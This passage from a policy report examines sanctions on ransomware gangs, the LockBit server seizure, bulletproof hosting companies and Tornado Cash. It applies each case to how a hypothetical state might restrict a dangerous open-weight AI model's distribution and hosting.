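The negotiators and payment brokers do most of the sanctions checks and were the least comfortable with them. British sanctions name individuals, but these people conceal their identities, and the victim usually sees only the name of a gang. The brokers compare cryptocurrency addresses, chat accounts, computer code and turns of phrase with those of known criminals. These comparisons are often inconclusive, and participants likened the decision to "rolling the dice". They had asked officials what checks would be sufficient and had not got a clear answer.

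One broker refused to make a payment that seemed likely to reach a sanctioned person, so the client went to another firm, which paid. The broker believed that some of the money then reached someone on the sanctions list, because ransoms are usually split 80% to the affiliate and 20% to the ransomware's developers. MacColl and colleagues note that careful firms were probably overrepresented at the workshop, so practice in the rest of the market may well be worse.

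Some of this weakness is deliberate. The authorities could have sanctioned whole brands of ransomware, which would have made paying a ransom to those brands illegal whoever was behind the attack. Participants said the authorities named individuals instead partly to avoid punishing victims a second time by leaving them no way to pay.

Workshop participants could not say how large any of these effects were. It is hard to tell when a criminal feels vulnerable, and sanctions usually coincide with arrests, hacking by the police and quarrels among the criminals. One participant cited a steep fall in payments to LockBit in late 2024, but police had broken into the gang's systems that year, in addition to the sanctions on its administrator. This uncertainty matters a good deal to a government that has only sanctions available, though one that uses all these tools together may not need to know which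 of them worked.

Current and former officials from Britain, the United States and the European Union discussed state-backed hackers at a second RUSI meeting in September 2025. They concluded that sanctions rarely stop an operation but can "toxify" a network, so that exchanges and other suppliers avoid it. They found little consistent data on whether sanctions had frozen any assets or reduced attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Cyber Ecosystems Weakened by Sanctions, Report Reveals*.

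The participants preferred the American practice of naming individuals, because people keep their identities when a group dissolves or rebrands. Evil Corp's history only partly supports this preference. The NCA could still recognise Ryzhenkov years later, but only with LockBit's internal data, which his victims did not have when they decided whether to pay.

The September meeting also recommended more sanctions on the businesses that supply hackers. Britain, the United States and Australia had already sanctioned Zservers, a Russian hosting company. In July 2026 the United States sanctioned both a VPN service that hid ransomware gangs' locations and a man who sold tools for disguising malicious software, according to SC Media's *U.S. sanctions VPN provider and cryptor seller for aiding ransomware gangs* (2026).

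### Breaches in Britain

For years OFSI had no cases, even though negotiators suspect that payments reach sanctioned people. In The Record's *British authorities have never detected a breach of ransomware sanctions*, OFSI confirmed that it had received no reports of payments to anyone on the British cyber list, which then had 29 people and five entities. Either victims were obeying the law or OFSI was failing to notice when they broke it, and the workshop's story of the client who changed brokers makes complete obedience hard to believe.

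The figure is also not evidence about Evil Corp, which Britain had not yet sanctioned. Officials told The Record that stopping payments was only part of the purpose of sanctions. They also use the sanctions list to expose criminals and set them against each other, and sometimes leave a suspect off it so that he feels safe enough to travel.

The report is now partly out of date. By February 2026 OFSI was investigating up to five suspected breaches of the cyber sanctions, all involving financial firms, according to Mishcon de Reya's *OFSI investigates first cyber sanctions breaches after five years of dormancy* (2026). The sanctions list had grown to 95 names. OFSI had not issued a warning letter or a fine, or referred a case for prosecution, and it had not disclosed whether any of the suspected breaches involved a ransom payment.

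Fear of a penalty can change behaviour even when nobody is penalised, and workshop participants said that it did. That fear may fade if years pass without any punishment.

### Money within reach and a known recipient

Sanctions of this kind work only if the money comes from, or passes through, people whom the sanctioning state can punish, and if those people can tell who will receive it. Ransomware often meets the first condition because many victims are in the United States and Europe. Evil Corp survived by making it hard to tell that it was the recipient.

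A ban on all ransom payments would remove the need to identify the recipient. On 3 December 2026 the British government announced plans to ban all ransom payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, in the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026). A hospital would then break the law by paying any gang, whatever the gang called itself. Medium-sized and large businesses could still pay but would have to report attacks, which should make illegal payments harder to hide.

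Such a ban still affects only payments from Britain. *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (Zorz, 2026) reports that participants at another RUSI workshop, in early 2025, estimated that British victims were probably less than a tenth of the world total. Some doubted that a ban would prevent many attacks, since most gangs attack whoever is vulnerable, regardless of country.

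Suppose that Country D sanctions the company in Country A that developed Heron. If the company gives the weights away, the first condition fails, because people who download Heron don't pay for it and D's banks have no payment to block. Whether a ban on dealings could cover a free download is a legal question similar to one that American sanctions on the software Tornado Cash raised. Sanctions could still deprive the company of other income, such as sales of a different product in D, and that might persuade it not to publish its next model.

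If the company sells access to Heron instead, sanctions are much more likely to work. The company needs customers to know its name, so it can't rebrand every few months as Evil Corp did. Unlike a hospital with locked files, most of its customers could switch to another model, so D would have less reason to go easy on them if they kept paying. The sanctions would hurt customers who used the company's models for lawful work.

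D would not have to pursue each customer, because payments often pass through a few large companies. In March 2026 OFSI fined an Irish subsidiary of Apple £390,000 for passing on app revenue to Okko, a Russian streaming service, according to Steptoe's *OFSI makes first use of new settlement mechanism*. The subsidiary had made two payments, worth about £636,000, from a British bank account. Okko was not on the sanctions list, but its owner was. OFSI imposed the fine even though it found no evidence that Apple's subsidiary knew this. An app store that collected subscriptions for Heron's developer would run the same risk.

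However, the penalty came almost three and a half years after Apple's subsidiary reported the payments itself in October 2022. Open-weight models improve so quickly that Heron could be obsolete before D fined anyone for paying for it. Most of the benefit would have to come from companies that stopped dealing with the developer as soon as D listed it.

Paid access becomes harder to control once the weights are public. D's sanctions on the developer would not cover payments to a rival host, because the developer does not own the host or receive any of the money. D could sanction each new host by name, or it could forbid its residents to pay anyone for access to Heron, much as Britain plans to forbid hospitals to pay any gang. With a ban, D would not have to identify who was being paid, but its payment companies would need to recognise Heron when a host sold it under another name.

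Sanctions would not work against someone who anonymously uploaded a modified version of Heron for free, because D would have no payment to block and no name to put on the list.

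## The seizure of LockBit's servers

In February 2024 the NCA, working with police from nine other countries, took over the websites and servers of LockBit, the ransomware service that Evil Corp's deputy leader had used. LockBit was then the largest ransomware group in the world. Its leader lived in Russia, which took no part in the operation.

### The ransomware rental business

LockBit appeared in 2019. Its leader, known online as LockBitSupp, supplied affiliates with the ransomware and a control panel, a private website where they ran their attacks. He also ran a leak site, a public page with the names and stolen files of victims who had not paid.

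An affiliate who had broken into a company's network used the panel to make a build, a version of the ransomware for that victim. The build locked the company's files and left a note with a link to a chat page, where the affiliate named a price. In most ransomware services the victim pays the developer, who passes on the affiliate's share, but LockBit's affiliates collected the ransom themselves and sent LockBitSupp the usual 20%. He made sure they paid by keeping the decryption tools, so an affiliate could not unlock a victim's files without him.

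LockBit attacked more than 2,500 victims in at least 120 countries and took at least $500 million in ransoms, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian National with Developing and Operating LockBit Ransomware*. LockBitSupp's share was at least $100 million. In 2023 LockBit accounted for a quarter of all victims named on leak sites, about twice as many as its nearest rival, according to the security company Secureworks, quoted in Computer Weekly's *A landscape forever altered?* (2025).

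LockBitSupp worked hard on LockBit's brand. He gave interviews and paid people $1,000 to get the LockBit logo tattooed. After an affiliate attacked a children's hospital in December 2022, LockBitSupp apologised, supplied the decryption tool for free and announced that he had expelled the affiliate. The NCA later found that the affiliate had stayed in the programme and made another 127 builds of the ransomware.

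### Operation Cronos

The police called their campaign Operation Cronos. Eurojust, the European Union's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, opened a case in April 2022 at France's request (Eurojust, 2024). The NCA secretly got into LockBit's network and copied its data before anyone tried to shut the network down.

LockBit's sites went offline at about 8 p.m. London time on 19 February 2024. An hour later they came back with a notice that the NCA controlled them. By the next day the NCA had turned the leak site into a site about LockBit. The NCA kept the original design, including the countdown clocks LockBit had used to frighten victims, and used the clocks to announce arrests, indictments and technical reports. Affiliates who logged in to the control panel found a message, addressed to them personally, that the police might be in touch. The NCA published new material every day for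 a week and then closed the site.

Eurojust counted 34 servers taken down in eight countries: Britain, the United States, Australia, Switzerland and four European Union members (Finland, France, Germany and the Netherlands). Authorities in all eight helped with the operation. Police also froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts and arrested two people, one in Poland and one in Ukraine. The National Crime Agency reports in *International investigation disrupts the world’s most harmful cyber crime group* that 28 servers belonging to affiliates were also taken down and that it obtained the platform's source code.

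The servers also held more than 1,000 decryption keys, later rising to over 2,500. Japanese police, the NCA and the FBI developed free tools for recovering locked files, and by May the NCA had contacted nearly 240 British victims. Investigators found stolen data from companies that had paid LockBit to delete it, so any company considering a ransom now had proof that LockBit did not keep its promises.

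LockBitSupp had offered $10 million to anyone who could discover his name, and he doubled the offer when the NCA started a countdown to an announcement about him. The NCA did not name him in the February announcement, which disappointed many criminals. But it hinted that he had been talking to the police, and within an hour people on Telegram were calling him an informer.

On 7 May 2024 the United States, Britain and Australia named LockBit's leader as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian from Voronezh, and imposed sanctions on him, which made it legally risky to pay any LockBit affiliate. American prosecutors charged him with 26 offences and alleged that after the February seizure he had offered the police his services in return for the names of his competitors. The State Department offered up to $10 million for help in catching him.

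The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* reports that LockBit had 69 active affiliates after the seizure, down from 194 before it, and that its monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73%. The fall in affiliates is probably smaller than it looks, because 46 of the 194 had never built an attack. The 73% figure covers less than three months and comes from the agency that led the operation.

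The security company Trend Micro found a similar fall in attacks on its own customers. LockBit put up a new leak site within a week and soon listed 95 victims on it, but Trend Micro's *Unveiling the Fallout* traced more than two-thirds of them to attacks from before the seizure. Other victims had recently appeared on rival gangs' sites. Trend Micro was not a neutral observer, because it had helped the police by analysing LockBit's software, but others could repeat its method of comparing old posts and file dates.

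### The affiliate database

Much better evidence appeared on 7 May 2025, the first anniversary of the day Khoroshev was named. Someone broke into the new control panel that LockBit had launched with version 4.0 in December 2024, left a message telling its users not to commit crime, and published its database. Gray, Manatova and colleagues analysed the records, which run from 18 December 2024 to 29 April 2025, in *From Lamborghinis to Ladas* (2025).

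They first checked that the data was real and found two kinds of evidence that would have been hard to forge. Eighteen ransom payments on the Bitcoin blockchain matched the chats with victims, with commissions of about 20% going to LockBit. Of the 39 organisations that LockBit listed on its leak site in those months, 29 also appeared in the database.

The records suggest that LockBit had trouble finding good affiliates. Earlier affiliates had paid thousands of dollars to join, but now anyone could register within minutes for $777. Even this fee may have been optional. The database marked 43 people as having paid it in Bitcoin, but Gray and colleagues could find payments from only ten of them.

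Fifty-four of the 75 registered users made at least one build. Together they made 1,183 builds, and the researchers count 156 of these as having infected a target. After removing tests and duplicates, they counted 118 victims. Eighty-one of these negotiated and 18 paid a total of $2.46 million. One ransom of about $2.1 million made up 86% of this, and 65 of the 75 users earned nothing.

Gray and colleagues conclude that the share of compromised victims who paid fell from 54% under LockBit 3.0, the version before the seizure, to 11.5% under LockBit 4.0. This comparison is mistaken because the 54% is a share of affiliates. The NCA counted 148 affiliates who had built an attack, of whom 80 had apparently received at least one ransom, and the study treats these figures as numbers of attacks and victims. The 11.5% is the number of paying victims divided by the number of successful builds.

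The two sources do allow a comparison of affiliates with affiliates:

| | Before the seizure (NCA) | LockBit 4.0 (leaked database) |
|---|---|---|
| Registered affiliates | 194 | 75 |
| Made a build | 148 (76%) | 54 (72%) |
| Negotiated with a victim | 119 (61%) | 35 (47%) |
| Received a ransom | 80 (41%) | 10 (13%) |

The fall is still large, but the table exaggerates it because some of the earlier affiliates had more than a year and a half to get paid, while the later ones had at most about four months.

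Monthly averages avoid this problem, and they show that affiliates remained almost as active but were far less successful. Affiliates made about 340 builds a month between June 2022 and February 2024, and about 270 a month under LockBit 4.0. The number of victims who contacted them fell from about 100 a month to 27. Ransom income had averaged around $9 million a month over the group's first five years, but the leaked records show less than $0.6 million.

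The database may be incomplete. LockBitSupp dismissed the hacked system as a minor "lite panel", and if his best affiliates used a different one, the database would leave them out. However, Gray and colleagues examined cryptocurrency wallets from LockBit's whole history and found that its income fell sharply after Operation Cronos and barely recovered when version 4.0 came out.

It is also hard to say how much of the decline the police caused. Two leading criminal forums had banned LockBitSupp shortly before the seizure, and victims of all gangs have become less willing to pay. About 15% of the victims in the database paid, compared with roughly 23% across all groups in 2026, according to figures from the security company Check Point reported in *Ransomware victim numbers flat as active groups hit record* (Lagonsin, 2026). The operation probably explains most of LockBit's collapse, because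 the decline began when the police acted and was much steeper than the market's.

### LockBit 5.0 and the affiliates who left

In February 2025 Paul Foster, head of the NCA's cybercrime unit, told Computer Weekly that no one had reported a LockBit attack in Britain for more than four months. A researcher at a security company was still seeing LockBit attacks elsewhere, mostly on governments and hospitals. LockBit stopped naming new victims in the second quarter of 2025, according to the July edition of Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2025).

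The group returned in September 2025 with LockBit 5.0 and an entry deposit of about $500. In the first quarter of 2026 it listed 163 victims, the fourth-highest total of any group, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026). Check Point warns that some of these listings may be recycled or invented, as many were in 2024. Even if all are real, LockBit's share of listed victims was under 8%, compared with 20–30% before the seizure.

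The American share of LockBit's victims has also fallen, from more than half to about a fifth in early 2026, while the shares in Italy, Brazil and Turkey have grown. Check Point suspects that LockBit is avoiding countries that pursue ransomware gangs, though the new affiliates may simply come from different places. If the shift is deliberate, part of the benefit to the countries that ran Operation Cronos has come from attacks moving to other countries.

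Most affiliates were never arrested, and changing gangs is easy. LockBit had itself gained from this in December 2023, after police disrupted its rival ALPHV. LockBitSupp invited ALPHV's affiliates to join him, and 20 new accounts appeared that month. After February 2024, LockBit's affiliates moved to other services or began working alone.

Some started their own businesses. The founder of The Gentlemen had worked with LockBit and several other services before falling out with one of them, Qilin, over an unpaid commission of about $48,000. The Gentlemen began listing victims in September 2025 and was the third-largest group by early 2026. Leaked chats show that its administrator built the management panel in about three days with AI coding assistants, so a seized panel may now take much less work to replace than in 2024.

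Check Point counted 2,122 victims across all ransomware groups in the first quarter of 2026, more than twice the 977 in the first quarter of 2024, when the police seized LockBit's servers. The number of active groups grew from 51 to 71 over the same period and reached 93 in the second quarter of 2026. Operation Cronos badly damaged one gang, but there is little sign that it led to a lasting drop in ransomware attacks.

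### More victims and fewer payments

Victim numbers have kept rising. The research company Comparitech counted 2,627 claimed attacks in the third quarter of 2026, the most in any quarter, according to *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026). *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (Palmer, 2026) reports a different count of almost 3,000.

Payments have not followed the same trend. Lagonsin reports that the share of victims who pay has fallen for six years in a row, from 85% in 2019 to about 23%. Ransom payments visible on blockchains came to more than $820 million in 2025. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 organisations hit by ransomware, found that the median demand and the median payment had both dropped.

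The two measures can move in opposite directions because gangs mainly name the victims who refuse to pay. Suppose gangs attack 100 companies and list everyone who refuses. If 85 companies pay, 15 are listed. If only 23 pay, 77 are listed, about five times as many, although the number of attacks is the same and the gangs earn less.

Victim counts and payment totals also diverge for other reasons. One gang, Cl0p, added about 390 names in early 2025 by stealing data through a flaw in a single product, and mass thefts of this kind bring in less and less money. Companies with good backups can restore their files without paying. Gangs also have reasons to invent victims, as LockBit did. Payment totals cover only the wallets that analysts have connected to ransomware, and they depend heavily on a few very large ransoms.

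Payments are therefore the better measure of whether ransomware is profitable. Victim counts roughly indicate how many organisations it disrupts, because a company that refuses to pay may still lose weeks of work. Foster judged in early 2025 that the threat had stopped growing but had not shrunk, and victim counts since then suggest that the pause was temporary.

### Why Russia's help was unnecessary

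The police could act without Russia because some of the servers LockBit depended on were in countries whose police were willing to seize them. Affiliates needed a working panel to make ransomware builds and talk to victims, and victims needed a working site to negotiate on. LockBit also used suppliers that were harder to reach, such as Zservers, a Russian host.

But new servers are easy to rent, and LockBit had a new leak site running five days after the seizure. The loss of trust did more lasting damage. LockBit needed affiliates to trust that LockBitSupp would protect their identities and treat them fairly, and it needed victims to trust that paying would get their files back. The NCA used LockBit's own records to undermine both kinds of trust. Other criminals noticed that LockBitSupp blamed the break-in on a software flaw that had been public for more than six months, and at least one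 dealer in stolen network access refused to work with anyone from LockBit.

Trend Micro contrasts LockBit with Emotet and Qakbot, two networks of infected computers that returned within months of police taking them down. Buyers of those services could see whether the product worked, so the operators' reputation mattered less. Ransomware affiliates depend on the operator throughout an attack and can easily switch to another one.

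### Seizing a model's servers

A downloaded copy of Heron, the attack-writing model from Country A, would have none of these weaknesses. It runs on the user's own computer without contacting the developer. The user doesn't need a key from anyone and can test whether the model works without trusting the people who made it. The user's only worry might be that someone has tampered with the file, and comparing it with other copies would usually settle that.

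In September 2022 someone leaked the program LockBit used to build its ransomware, and criminals outside the group began to use it. Seizing LockBit's servers did not stop them, because they had never needed the servers. Trend Micro had to exclude their attacks when it measured the effect of the operation. Foster said the NCA always knew it could not wipe LockBit out completely, since code that has been online is more or less permanently available.

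A company that hosts Heron for paying customers is more like LockBit. It needs servers that are always on, and it keeps accounts, payment details and perhaps a record of what each customer asked the model to do. If any of those servers are in Country D or a cooperative state, the police could seize them, perhaps after secretly monitoring them. Customers who use Heron for crime would then wonder whether the police had read their requests. Other hosts could also start to worry about their own security, as rival gangs did after the break-in at LockBit.

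Police would still find it harder to put Heron's host out of business than LockBit. LockBit's affiliates lost access to decryption tools for attacks already under way, but Heron's customers could move to another host with the same weights and continue almost immediately. Police would also find no keys that could undo past attacks, though the host's records might help them warn victims. The states that seized LockBit's servers agreed that extortion was a crime. If hosting Heron is legal in Country C, its police have no reason to raid the host, and Country D can seize only what the host keeps outside Country C.

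## Hosting companies that ignore complaints: Zservers, Aeza and Media Land

LockBit's affiliates often rented internet addresses from Zservers, a company in Barnaul, Russia, that advertised on criminal forums, according to The Record. Zservers was a bulletproof host, a hosting company that knowingly serves criminals and ignores complaints and court orders. Western governments sanctioned three such Russian companies in 2025: Zservers in February, Aeza in July and Media Land in November. All three had front companies or servers in countries that cooperate with one another against cybercrime.

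### What a bulletproof host buys

A bulletproof host, like an honest one, mainly sells servers and internet addresses. Its customers use them to control infected computers, spread malicious software and run fake login pages. CISA's *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), guidance the American cybersecurity agency wrote with partners in five other countries, notes that some of these hosts demand burdensome paperwork before considering a takedown request.

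The host has to buy several things itself. It gets internet addresses from a regional registry or leases them from another company. It pays larger networks to carry its traffic to the rest of the internet, a service called transit. It also needs space in a data centre and a way for customers to pay. If it runs its own network, it needs a network number too, which other networks use to direct traffic to its addresses.

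Many bulletproof hosts rent servers and IP addresses from legitimate companies and resell them. These suppliers may not know who the final customers are, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *“Bulletproof” hosting providers* (2025).

### McColo and the loss of transit

Criminals used McColo, a California hosting company that ran its own network, to control several of the largest spam botnets. In November 2008 Brian Krebs, then a reporter at the Washington Post, sent evidence of this to the two larger networks that connected McColo to the internet. Both cut McColo off without waiting for a court order. By most estimates at the time, the world's spam fell by roughly two-thirds almost immediately. It returned to its earlier volume by about March 2009, after the spammers had found other hosts and built new botnets.

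A few emails led to four months of much less spam, which was a good result for so little effort. But McColo was unusually vulnerable because it depended on two suppliers and so much of the abuse came from one network. Later hosts avoided both weaknesses by mixing their customers in with the lawful customers of many other companies.

### The records of MaxiDed

In May 2018 Dutch and Thai police closed MaxiDed, a bulletproof host registered in Dominica, and seized its servers. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) analysed seven years of MaxiDed's internal records. When it closed, MaxiDed was advertising 2,921 server packages that allowed abuse, while the largest of the five rivals in the study had 55.

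MaxiDed owned almost none of the servers it offered. Fourteen outside merchants found servers at ordinary hosting companies and listed them on its website, and MaxiDed took 20% of each sale. Customers paid in advance and got no refund if the server's owner shut it down. They limited their losses by renting for short periods, especially for the riskiest uses. At most 23% of the servers in any risk category were shut down early.

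The researchers looked for suppliers that the police could have pressed:

- **Hosting companies.** The merchants used servers from 394 companies. Fifteen of these provided half of the abuse-tolerating servers that MaxiDed sold, but the merchants could have moved to the others. Servers were also plentiful, since only about a fifth of the abuse-tolerating packages ever found a buyer.
- **Merchants.** Two merchants offered 89% of these packages and made 70% of the sales. They would have been good targets, but even the customers did not know they existed. Public address records rarely showed that anyone had sublet a server, and none of the records the researchers checked pointed to MaxiDed.
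- **Payment companies.** The online payment service WebMoney brought in about $1.5 million of MaxiDed's $3.4 million in revenue, and losing it would have hurt in the early years. PayPal became much harder for MaxiDed to use in 2015. By 2018, however, MaxiDed accepted bitcoin and several other cryptocurrencies.

MaxiDed's thin profit margin may have been the best target for enforcement. Customers typically paid only 40–54% more for a server that allowed abuse than for one that did not. The company made about $280,000 in seven years, before wages and office costs, and lost money in 2017. Noroozian and colleagues suggest that even a small rise in costs could have made the business unsustainable.

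That conclusion is less certain than the figures behind it. MaxiDed's operators also ran DepFile, a file-sharing service whose files included child sexual abuse material. DepFile made $4.4 million and never paid the roughly $400,000 it owed MaxiDed for servers. The operators could have afforded to run MaxiDed at a loss because it supplied their more profitable business. The takedown also left the merchants free to sell through someone else.

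### Zservers: sanctions and a seizure

On 11 February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers. Britain also sanctioned six employees and XHOST, a front company in the UK, according to the UK government's *New UK sanctions target Russian cybercrime network*.

Dutch police raided an Amsterdam data centre the next day and took 127 servers that Zservers used. The Record's *Dutch police say they took down 127 servers* reports that the raid followed a long investigation and that police also found links to Conti, another ransomware gang. Zservers had almost no time after the announcement to move its machines or delete their contents.

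Stark Industries, a host that hackers linked to Russia often used, had more warning. News that the European Union was about to sanction its owners, two Moldovan brothers, leaked about 12 days before the announcement in May 2025. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reports that the brothers moved many of Stark's addresses to a new Moldovan company. Other assets went to WorkTitans, a Dutch company. GreyNoise, which monitors suspicious internet traffic, saw the activity move to the Dutch company's network between August and November, and by 10 November the Moldovan company's network was almost empty.

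The new arrangement lasted until 18 May 2026, when Dutch investigators arrested two men connected with WorkTitans and seized more than 800 servers, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). The investigators suspect the men of making resources available to people under EU sanctions. One of the men denies evading sanctions and says the equipment and customers changed hands before the sanctions took effect. The EU's sanctions gave the investigators a basis for acting against a supplier in the Netherlands, but they took a year to act.

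### Aeza: a new network in nine days

The United States sanctioned Aeza Group, of St Petersburg, on 1 July 2025, along with four of its leaders, two Russian subsidiaries and a British branch that leased IP addresses to criminals. Russian police had already arrested two of the owners because Aeza hosted Blacksprut, an online drug market, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*. Russia evidently did not tolerate every kind of customer. The company stayed open after the arrests because a third owner ran it while the other two were away.

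The security company Silent Push tracked Aeza's move to a new network. On 10 July a registry allocated a new network number, which the company Hypercore operated. Aeza's addresses had begun to move there by 20 July, and the network soon held more than 2,100 of them. Silent Push sells this kind of monitoring, but public routing data confirmed the move for at least one block of addresses.

The count does not show how many customers stayed. Most probably had little reason to leave, because a server can keep the same address when a different network starts carrying its traffic. Switching networks mainly gets around blocks on the host's old network number. CISA says a host can get a new number in two to five business days.

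On 19 November, four months after the addresses began to move, the United States sanctioned Hypercore, a company registered in Britain. SecurityWeek's *US and Allies Sanction Russian Bulletproof Hosting Service Providers* reports that the United States also sanctioned Aeza's new director and supporting companies in Serbia and Uzbekistan. Britain sanctioned Aeza Group the same day, but the list in the UK government's *UK smashes Russian cybercrime networks responsible for attacks on UK businesses* does not include Hypercore.

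Cutting off Aeza's internet transit was a more promising approach than sanctioning the company by name. On 6 November Lawrence S. (2025), a researcher at the security company Recorded Future, wrote that about half of Aeza's addresses still reached the internet through aurologic, a German company. Recorded Future's *Malicious Infrastructure Finds Stability with aurologic GmbH* describes aurologic as a central supplier to many high-risk networks. An American order does not directly oblige a German company to drop a customer, though the company risks sanctions itself if it keeps helping. If Germany had required aurologic to drop Aeza, Aeza would have had to find another carrier for about half its addresses, which is harder than registering a new company.

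### Media Land

Media Land, also based in St Petersburg, had served LockBit, Evil Corp and another ransomware gang, Black Basta. Its head, Alexander Volosovik, had been active in cybercrime since at least 2010. The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned the company and its leading figures in November 2025.

An American grand jury had already charged Volosovik, two associates and two companies in December 2024, but prosecutors kept the charges sealed until July 2026, presumably in case one of the three travelled. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Russian Nationals and Two Companies Indicted for International Cybercrimes*, Media Land's criminal customers targeted 42 victims in 21 American states, and losses exceeded $62 million. The company also had equipment in China, Finland, the Netherlands and the United States, and the last three could seize what was on their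 soil without asking Russia.

Britain's National Crime Agency said the sanctions would inhibit criminals' ability to plan, launch and profit from attacks, but gave no measurements. Recorded Future (2026), reviewing the previous year, found that high-risk networks had kept operating despite sanctions and police pressure by rebranding quickly and abusing the system for allocating addresses. The sanctions therefore seem to have delayed hosts and cost them some money, but rarely put them out of business. Seizures did more immediate damage, because a host cannot replace hundreds of machines through paperwork alone.

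### A repository of forbidden weights

Suppose Country B refuses to order a repository to delete Heron, which Country D has banned. D can look for the repository's suppliers in friendly countries, as the Dutch police did. Police there might seize any servers the repository rents, and the government might order local networks to stop carrying the repository's traffic.

The repository can respond as Aeza did, or move everything to Country B and buy transit from a local carrier. D could then tell its own internet providers to block the repository's addresses. CISA recommends filters against bulletproof hosts but warns that blocking a whole network can cut off lawful users. That harm would be greater if the repository held Heron alongside thousands of harmless models. D's residents could also still reach the repository through a VPN.

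Even a complete block on the repository would not remove Heron, because people can share the file peer to peer. In a peer-to-peer network, each person who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to seize and no host to pay. Someone leaked LLaMA this way in March 2023, about a week after Meta announced the model and offered it only to approved researchers. Pressure on repositories may put off casual users, but it is unlikely to stop a determined attacker.

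### Storing a model and serving it

Running a large model for many customers is much harder than storing it. GLM-5, which Z.ai released in February 2026 as the first of the series that includes GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, has 744 billion parameters. At one byte each, a common format for running models, the file is about 750 gigabytes. It fits on an ordinary one-terabyte drive. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a copy takes about 100 minutes:

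750 gigabytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 1 gigabit per second = 6,000 seconds

A host has to keep the whole file in fast memory to serve the model at a useful speed. GLM-5 uses only about 40 billion of its parameters to produce each token, or fragment of text, but it uses a different selection each time. A home computer that read 40 gigabytes from a fast drive, at seven gigabytes per second, would need almost six seconds per token, or more than an hour and a half for a 1,000-token answer. Keeping some parameters in memory would speed this up, and an expensive workstation can run a compressed copy slowly for one user, but neither would support a business.

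A commercial host would use chips such as Nvidia's H200, which has 141 gigabytes of fast memory. Six could hold the file but would leave little room for customers' requests. Hosts normally use eight, which have 1,128 gigabytes in total and leave about 380 gigabytes for requests.

Running a model costs far more than storing it. MaxiDed typically charged $146 a month for a physical server on which it allowed abuse, and a similar machine with a large enough drive could store GLM-5. If an H200 rents for $3 an hour, running the model on eight of them would cost about $17,300 a month, more than a hundred times as much. If each group of eight can handle 100 customers at once, a service with 10,000 customers online would need 800 chips, at about $1.7 million a month.

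| | Storing GLM-5 | Serving GLM-5 to 10,000 customers at once |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | One drive | About 800 H200 chips |
| Monthly cost | About $150 for a rented server | About $1.7 million |
| Can users do it without a host? | Yes, peer to peer | No |

The prices and the number of customers per group are assumptions, but the difference is so large that moderate errors would not change the conclusion. A host of this size would have trouble copying MaxiDed, because it could not discard its servers every few weeks and far fewer than 394 companies could replace them. It would also need steady income from many customers, and Country D could look for their payments. If the host were in a safe-haven state and owned its chips, Country D could not seize them, but it might be able to stop the host from buying more.

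But attackers do not need a service for 10,000 people. Someone with a copy of the weights could spend $240 to rent eight chips for ten hours, perhaps from a lawful company that did not know which model the chips were running. MaxiDed's riskiest customers similarly rented servers for short periods and expected to lose some of them. CISA advises internet providers to check customers' identities and bank details before leasing to them, and a company that rents out chips could do the same.

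Smaller models need even less hardware. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to run on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. If a model of that size became as good at hacking as Heron, an attacker could buy the hardware and run the model without a hosting company.

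## Tornado Cash: sanctions on published code

In August 2022 the United States sanctioned Tornado Cash, a mixer, which is software that hides where cryptocurrency came from. It runs on Ethereum, a public blockchain that thousands of computers around the world maintain, and its developers cannot switch it off. Unlike LockBit, it had no servers for police to seize, and unlike Aeza, it did not rent addresses or transit. That makes it a close parallel to a model whose weights are already public.

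### How the mixer works

Anyone can read the history of an Ethereum account, so a thief who moves stolen coins leaves a trail. Tornado Cash breaks the trail by pooling equal deposits, as Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025) explain in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*. To hide 1 ETH, a unit of Ethereum's currency, a user sends it to a shared pool with a number computed from a secret. Later the user submits a zero-knowledge proof, showing that they know the secret behind one of the deposits without revealing which one. Tornado Cash checks the proof and pays 1 ETH to a new address. An observer can tell only that the money came from someone in the pool, so each user is better hidden when many others use it.

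The pools are smart contracts, programs that run automatically on the blockchain. In May 2020 the developers gave up their power to alter them. Since then nobody has been able to change, delete or restrict the pools, according to Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025).

Nobody can repair Tornado Cash's immutable smart contracts. On 6 December 2026, the Ethereum Foundation warned that today's computers can attack the cryptography Tornado Cash relies on, and it urged users to withdraw their money (Abrams, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*).

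### The designation and the court ruling

OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, alleged that Tornado Cash had laundered $7 billion, including at least $455 million stolen on behalf of North Korea, according to Ledger Insights' *NY Fed paper*. The $7 billion was close to the total amount that had ever passed through the mixer, including lawful money. Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, linked about $1.5 billion to crime.

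GitHub, the American website where the developers kept their source code, removed the code and suspended their accounts. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University who used the code in his teaching, soon posted a copy. In September 2022 the Treasury said that Americans could still copy, publish and discuss the code, though they could not send money through the program. GitHub then restored the code. The pools kept running throughout because they did not depend on GitHub.

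Six users sued the Treasury, including one who had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine anonymously. American sanctions law lets the government block property in which a foreigner has an interest, so the case depended on whether the pools were property. A district court deferred to OFAC's broad definition of property and ruled for the government. It found that the organisation behind Tornado Cash had an interest in the contracts because they earned it revenue, according to BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*.

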